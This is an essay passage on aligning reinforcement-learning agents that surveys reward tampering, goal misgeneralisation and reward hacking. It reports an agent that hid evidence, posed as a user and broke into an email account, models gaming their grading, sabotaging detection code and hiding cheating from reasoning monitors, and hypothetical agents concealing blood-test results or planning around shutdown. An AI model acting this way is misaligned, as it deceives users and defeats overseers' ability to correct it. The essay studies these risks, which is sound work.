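The two arguments fit different kinds of agent. AIXI always selects the plan with the highest expected reward, so if that plan is to take over the source of its reward, AIXI will do it. Turner agrees about AIXI, but doubts that real trained systems are becoming more like it. A language model such as R1-Zero is at the other extreme. Rewards changed its weights during training, but it can write an answer without first calculating what reward the answer will earn.

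MuZero, Dreamer and Oak fall between the two, because they learn to predict rewards and use those predictions to plan or to improve their policies. MuZero's model of Go covers only the game, so it can't consider a plan to change the scoreboard. An Oak household robot's model would have to cover the house, including the tablet. However, the robot would also rely on a learned value function, which might rate clean plates highly and give the tablet no value until the robot had tried using it. Turner suspects the most important factor is how much of an agent's decision comes from searching through plans when it makes the decision. Cohen's argument fits an agent better the more it searches for plans with high predicted reward.

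A planner's incentive to tamper with its reward also depends on how it scores imagined futures. Suppose the robot considers rewriting its reward function so that everything earns 10. The plan scores very well if the robot adds up the rewards it would receive after the change, but very badly if it scores the imagined dirty kitchen with its current reward function. LeCun's robot would use its current function, since it judges imagined states with a fixed cost module. This removes the incentive to rewrite the function, but not necessarily the incentive to give it misleading input. If the function scores what the camera shows, a photograph of a clean kitchen would still earn a good score.

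### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agents still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level, so their skills had carried over without the intended goal. The problem became much less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

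The result supports Turner's point that training can teach an agent to pursue something that merely coincided with reward. It doesn't test Cohen's argument, because these small agents did no planning and had no access to the source of their reward. The remedy was also unusually easy to find because the designers knew the coin's position was the problem. In a kitchen, more things coincide with reward than anyone could list.

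An agent that never stops learning has some protection against goal misgeneralisation. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why AI built mainly by RL would be hard to align, points out that such an agent soon gets feedback on whatever it does. A CoinRun agent that kept training would miss a few coins, earn no reward and start to change. Byrnes thinks the problem would remain important for continual learners in two situations: when the agent does something irreversible, such as permanently editing its reward function or creating another powerful AI, and when it deliberately avoids experience that would change its goals, as people avoid addictive drugs. Continual learning is therefore an advantage of Sutton's design, but it helps least with the most dangerous mistakes.

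### Reward hacking in language models

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30%, at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, the model was supposed to speed up a program, but instead it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in under 1% of attempts. The difference may be because the model could often see the scoring code in the research tasks. Rates of cheating are therefore hard to interpret unless we know what opportunities the model had to cheat.

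The newer models in Epoch AI's 2026 test of AI research did something similar when they repeated experiments until they got a lucky score, so the problem had not simply disappeared as models improved. In all these cases, models found an unintended way to score well on a task, but none of these cases shows a model trying to control its reward for its own sake.

A 2024 experiment at Anthropic tested that more directly. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model altered the code in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as evidence for his view, since the model could easily have done so more often. However, a similar model without the earlier training never altered the code, so the trained model had carried over some of what it had learned from milder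 gaming.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking can also lead to much broader misbehaviour. Their experiment worked like this:

1. They gave a pretrained model additional documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so that the tests appear to pass.
2. They trained it by RL on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which these tricks worked.
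3. Once the model had learned to cheat, they tested it in situations that had nothing to do with those tasks.

When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained private reasoning about hiding harmful aims. The training had never rewarded either behaviour. The researchers had taught the model ways to hack its reward and chosen tasks where they worked, so the results show that reward hacking can lead to these behaviours but don't measure how often it does in normal training.

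The same study offers the best evidence that developers can reduce such behaviour. Training on human preferences made the model behave well in ordinary conversations but left much of the misbehaviour in other tasks. Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better, reducing the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%. This suggests that the model had linked cheating with being a dishonest or hostile character, and that the instruction broke the link. The model still cheated on nearly every task, so developers also need tests that are harder to fool.

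### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard way of training language models on human preferences. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that this training gives AI an incentive to get high scores, not to help people. They also warned that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things", which is close to Bostrom's thesis.

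Christiano's main example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field reports it, a Claude agent working on a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of its actions and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This looks more like Bostrom's instrumental goals than an attempt to seize reward, because the agent deceived the maintainer in order to complete the task. The incident shows that a model trained partly on human preferences is capable of such behaviour, though not how common it is.

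*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals would run the world, and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the chance at roughly 50% if AI development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

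These probabilities are one expert's judgement, and no experiment on reward hacking could establish them. His claim about training has much better evidence, since METR and Anthropic both saw models exploit the way people scored them. His worry doesn't depend on whether Cohen or Turner is right, because an agent that pursues something other than reward would still have a reason to stop people from changing its goals.

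Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel, Christiano gives no current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will help find a solution while they improve themselves.

### Agents without human text

All these language models had learned from human text before RL began, unlike the system that Ineffable Intelligence reportedly plans to build. Reward hacking would probably occur in such a system too, because it doesn't depend on text. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent from scratch on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Goal misgeneralisation should also occur, since the CoinRun agents weren't trained on human text either.

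The spread of misbehaviour in Anthropic's 2025 study may not occur in an agent that has never read human writing. If misbehaviour spread because human writing links cheating with bad character, such an agent would not learn that link, and might cheat on tests without becoming hostile elsewhere. Pretraining may also make reward-seeking more likely. Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a pretrained model already knows what reward is when RL begins and has read that clever AIs try to get it. A robot without pretraining would form many of its habits before it could know what reward is.

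Good behaviour probably carries over least. Byrnes argues that today's models are mostly pleasant because they got most of their abilities by imitating people, and picked up human habits and values along the way. He illustrates this with invented probabilities of producing a difficult proof, which are 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1% for a pretrained model and 30% for a model after all its RL. Pretraining would then account for about 156 bits of the improvement and RL for only about 8. Byrnes expects models to become less trustworthy as RL contributes more, because RL on checkable tasks rewards success however the model achieves it.

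An agent that learns only by RL can watch people without taking on their values. In Byrnes's example, it sees a man queue for ice cream and learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants some. Similarly, it could learn exactly what upsets people and still have no reason to avoid upsetting them. Any concern for people would have to come from its reward. But a reward based on what people observe would give the same score to an agent that does no harm and one that does harm without getting caught.

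Silver and colleagues could reply that an agent that lives among people will usually get more reward by cooperating. Byrnes accepts that this might be true 95% of the time, but expects the agent to stop cooperating in the other 5%. A perfect reward maximiser would do so, but a trained agent might not. The CoinRun agents kept running right even when this no longer brought them reward, and a habit of cooperation might persist in the same way. However, continual learning, which would correct the CoinRun agents' mistake, would also tend to teach an agent when it can get more reward by not cooperating.

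## Whether adjustable rewards could keep such an agent safe

If an agent may stop cooperating when it would gain by doing so, people need some way to correct it. Silver and Sutton propose a two-level reward, in which a user's reports of satisfaction adjust the reward that the agent maximises. They admit that learning from experience will increase some risks, because an agent that acts by itself for months gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

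Silver and Sutton then claim three safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and it could also notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. Second, people could correct a bad reward step by step. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them, but Silver and Sutton expect the reward to be changed in response to signs of human concern long before that. They compare this to people changing the targets they set for each other when somebody games them, and admit that neither process guarantees a perfect result. Third, experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement.

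The last benefit looks weak. Drug trials will remain slow, but research on learning algorithms happens on computers. DiscoRL's learning rule came from agents playing video games. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has hired Junhyuk Oh, who worked on DiscoRL, and Kahn infers that the company will automate some of its own RL research. An AI could therefore become much better at learning before it had to wait for a drug trial.

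### Why correction might stop working

Steven Byrnes replied in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably come from RL agents, and he works full time on how to align them. But he expects Silver and Sutton's plan to produce an agent that is indifferent to whether people live or die. His argument goes roughly like this:

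1. Nobody knows how to prevent reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation in general. Developers get by with a loop: they train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the training environment, and try again.
2. The loop works only while the agent can't interfere with it. A good enough planner will foresee that its programmers might switch it off and will plan around that, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.
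3. As with the ice cream queue, understanding people doesn't make an agent care about them. Unless the reward makes kindness worthwhile in itself, the agent will be kind only when that serves its other aims.
4. Every reward that Silver and Sutton suggest would pay a sufficiently capable agent more for some harmful plan than for good service.
5. User feedback that selects among these rewards is therefore selecting among bad options. Byrnes calls a reward function with 100 adjustable weights a "100-dimensional snake pit".

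If Byrnes is right, everything could look fine for years while developers built increasingly impressive and profitable agents without making any progress on alignment, until one was capable enough to deceive them. He doesn't expect early warnings to help much, because developers who caught an agent in a clumsy lie would train that lie away and think they had solved the problem.

The fourth premise is the boldest. Byrnes supports it with examples of rewards that an agent could exploit, and offers to find the flaw in any other reward function someone writes down. This challenge is fair, but it doesn't prove the premise, and Byrnes himself thinks a safe reward function probably exists. The second premise requires an agent to know about its own training and plan far ahead. A household assistant that learns for years could well do both, and Silver and Sutton want agents with long-term goals.

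### A health agent, from honest mistakes to hidden ones

Suppose a health agent gets readings from a user's watch, and the user gives it a satisfaction score from 0 to 10 every week. At first, the reward function depends mostly on steps, so the agent recommends long walks. The user's knee begins to hurt, and the score falls from 8 to 4. Further training adds a penalty for an uneven stride, which the watch can detect, and the agent recommends shorter walks. Nobody had to think of sore knees in advance. Silver and Sutton's method should work well for mistakes like this.

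The watch also counts some arm movements as steps. After trying many suggestions, the agent finds that the count rises most when it recommends drumming lessons. (In Byrnes's more extreme version, the agent takes the tracker and attaches it to a paint shaker.) The user sees 15,000 steps for a day spent mostly on a stool, and complains. The reward function then learns to count only steps that come with a change of location. The feedback corrected this reward hack only because the user could see the number was wrong.

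Now suppose the agent recommends a supplement that helps the user sleep but slowly damages their liver. The agent sees the results of a blood test before the user does. If it reports them, the user stops taking the supplement, sleeps badly and gives scores of 5 instead of 8 for the next 20 weeks, so the agent loses 60 points. If it hides them and the user finds out, the scores drop to 0 for 20 weeks, so it loses 160 points. Hiding the results therefore gives the agent a higher expected score if the chance of discovery is below 60/160, or 37.5%.

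This can happen without the agent planning it. If the agent happens to mention bad results in some weeks and omit them in others, it will score better in the weeks when it omits them, and training will reinforce the omission. The high scores will also make the reward function seem to need no correction.

A doctor who tested the user independently could make discovery likely enough that honesty would earn the agent more reward than deception. This would be a good defence, but it comes from the doctor, not the two-level reward. It also works only while the agent can't influence the tests, and an agent that books its user's appointments already has some influence over them.

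The agent may also have a reason to influence changes to its reward. If it scores the future with its present reward function, it gains by keeping the user content so that the function doesn't change. If it counts the rewards it will actually receive, it gains by steering the user towards a function that is easy to satisfy. Treating the user's feedback as the overall reward doesn't help because, as Byrnes points out, the agent could then gain by forcing the user to give high scores. A designer could try to build an agent that ignores future changes to its reward, but the essay doesn't propose one.

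User feedback should therefore fix mistakes that the user can see, which probably include most of those an early product would make. But it gives an agent a reason to hide the others, and a more capable agent will be better at hiding them.

### Replies to Byrnes

Silver said on Google DeepMind's podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains. He described an agent that understands people's signals of distress and happiness and would change its behaviour once its paperclip-making began to upset them. Byrnes answers that an agent rewarded for reducing signs of distress could also earn that reward by suppressing the signs or altering the people.

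Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes responded there. Sutton also told a conference in September 2025 that certain people and organisations stoke an exaggerated fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Even if that is true of some people, it doesn't answer an argument about which behaviour a reward would reinforce. In another talk, Sutton objected that people are worrying about AIs that don't exist yet. But Byrnes uses the way future agents would learn to predict how they will behave, as Sutton does in his essay with Silver.

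A commenter on Byrnes's post made a better objection, that companies may have to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable agents. AlphaZero could train to a superhuman level because it could not fake a win at Go. An AI trained to do research that learned to write convincing papers with false results would be useless, so progress would stall until somebody fixed its reward.

Byrnes replied that a company could delay the reward. For example, it could ask an agent to earn a billion dollars, and press a reward button only after the money had been in the bank for a while and someone had checked how the agent got it. People can judge a result without knowing how to produce it, just as they can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He compared the button to an addictive drug that only the company can supply. The agent would become very good at making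 money, and would do as it was told until it could seize the button.

This works for jobs whose failures show up reasonably soon. The commenter's objection is stronger where failures take years to appear, as with the liver damage, because the reward would come too late to help much in training. But a company could also sell bad medical advice for years before anyone noticed, so it wouldn't necessarily have to fix the problem to stay profitable.

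Other researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a method called MONA, in which an overseer judges each step in advance and later results don't affect the agent's reward. A health agent trained this way would gain no reward by hiding a blood test result that arrived a month later. But MONA relies on the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to remove, so an expert could again reject an odd but effective exercise plan. Byrnes also finds MONA too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that general intelligence probably needs long-term goals, though he regrets it.

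### What human data contributes to safety

Huang and Lin, whose firm invested in Ineffable Intelligence, describe its aim as "a mind that is not a copy of our own". Today's models are manageable in large part because they imitate people.

A developer can tell a language model, in one sentence, not to hide bad news from patients. The model may disobey, but it already has the concepts of hiding, news and patients. Byrnes points out that a reward function is written in source code, so for an agent trained without human text, somebody would have to write a program that recognises hiding or learns to recognise it. Even if the agent later learned language by living among people, it would still need a reason to follow the instruction.

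Because language models pick up human habits in pretraining, Byrnes counts a model's apparent niceness as some evidence that it really is nice. He wouldn't count the same behaviour as evidence in an agent that had learned only from reward, because such an agent would copy people only when it had a reason to. Similarly, a person is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

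Human text also contains lies, prejudice and detailed accounts of how to manipulate people. Silver and Sutton worry mostly about mistaken beliefs, and warn that an agent without grounding in the real world would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Mistaken beliefs can also be a safety problem. A health agent that trusted an old medical textbook might recommend a harmful treatment that an agent learning from patients' results would drop. An agent that had never read about deception would have to discover it for itself, but the blood test shows how easily ordinary feedback could teach it to deceive.

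Pretraining also gives developers reasoning they can read, although recent evidence on how far they can trust it is mixed. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers had one model monitor another for systematic cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating.

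Anthropic researchers reported a more discouraging result that spring, after adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The difference from OpenAI's result may be partly because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, whereas a complicated cheat takes several steps to work out. Finding a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning is therefore much more informative than finding none.

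Developers could not use even this partial check on an agent that reasoned in a language of its own, and would have to interpret its network directly. Human data doesn't make a model safe, but a company that leaves it out loses several means of control and needs other safeguards. Kahn reports who will run Ineffable's RL, science, engineering, computing and "mission acceleration", but doesn't mention anyone in charge of safety. This is weak evidence that nobody is, because the company declined to say more about the hires.

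### Three other designs

*Scalar reward is not enough* compares the 2021 paper's pebble collector to the paperclip maker, and argues that an agent with a single reward is dangerous even if it is intelligent. Vamplew and his co-authors would give the agent several separate rewards, including ones for safety and ethics. A reviewer would regularly examine the results and could change the priorities, order more training or add an overlooked objective.

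The agent would also ask for help, or shut down safely, when it was too unsure which trade-off people wanted. The paper's example is a parrot loose in an automated factory, where the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. If something went wrong, the agent could explain what it had traded for what. A health agent could report that it had traded an hour of the user's sleep for 3,000 more steps, which is much more informative than "this plan had the highest reward".

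This would make honest mistakes easier to find and fix. It would do less to prevent hacking, because each separate reward still depends on a measurement, and drumming would still raise the score for steps. A separate reward for liver health would help only if somebody had thought of it and the agent couldn't influence the test. Vamplew and his co-authors accept that a superintelligent agent might deceive its reviewers or reason in ways they couldn't follow, and they don't claim their approach would guarantee control. They still think such oversight is better than none, which seems right.

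Byrnes would change what the reward depends on. He thinks the human brain's reward function makes kindness and fitting in feel good in themselves, and he is trying to work out how, so that engineers could build something similar. He thinks it is important that this reward depends partly on what a person is thinking, and not only on what they do or what others see. Someone can feel guilty, for example, about a plan that nobody else will ever discover. A health agent with this kind of reward would lose some of it by deciding to hide the blood test, even if the user never found out.

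Unlike the two-level reward, this proposal would address hidden harm directly, but nobody knows how to build it, and Byrnes says he has no answer yet. People have these drives and still deceive each other, although designers might be able to strengthen some drives and weaken others, such as the desire for status. A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts could also teach it to think in ways that the reward function does not detect, much as OpenAI's penalty taught a model to hide its intentions.

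Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen (who also made the argument about reward tampering) and their co-authors propose avoiding agents altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that might account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. A language model learns to write what people write, whereas this system would treat a person's statement as something to explain. If a company's leaflet called the supplement safe, the system would consider whether the company had tested it or just wanted to sell it.

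A Scientist AI asked about the supplement might answer that the supplement has a 20% chance of damaging the user's liver. It would have no goal that depended on the user liking the answer. Bengio and his co-authors also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

This proposal would remove the health agent's incentive to hide the test, but it would also give up much of what Silver and Sutton want, because the system wouldn't pursue a goal for months or try things for itself. Someone could turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. If it were used as a guardrail, the system would have to predict the results of plans made by an agent that might be more capable. The proposal is most convincing for science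 and medical advice, where people often want an accurate answer more than an assistant that acts for them.

### Sutton's case for accepting succession

Sutton doubts that people should always keep control. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton told a 2023 conference that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that succession, in which AI or people enhanced by AI take over from humanity as it is now, is inevitable:

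1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton allows that the outcome could be good or bad, but encourages people to see it positively. He thinks building an intelligent machine would be a great success in people's effort, over thousands of years, to understand their own minds. He also sees it as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people would understand the minds they design and could improve them. He thinks we can choose to regard these machines as our offspring and be proud of them. He adds that humanity's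 record is poor and that most people have little influence over the future anyway.

His point about understanding is hard to reconcile with Oak. People might understand Oak's five pages of code, but not necessarily what the agent later learned.

Patel accepted all four steps, but his main objection was that people should still care which successor they get, even if some successor is inevitable. Someone in Russia in the early 1900s could have wanted change and still asked what kind before supporting a revolution. Parents shouldn't plan their children's whole lives, but they try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted there were, but said parents teach honesty without first settling what true morality is.

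Byrnes similarly objects that working adults could take everything from their retired parents and their pets but don't want to, and that a far more capable AI might treat people well for the same reason. He thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever with a global dictatorship, when developers could instead first try to make sure that it would care about people. Byrnes thinks Sutton is mistaken, but doesn't believe he wants humanity to die out.

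This objection succeeds, because the four steps concern who will have power and not how they will use it. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary. That condition is hard for AI developers to meet, because people can agree to hand over power only if they know what they are handing it to, and the health agent's user didn't even know about the blood test.
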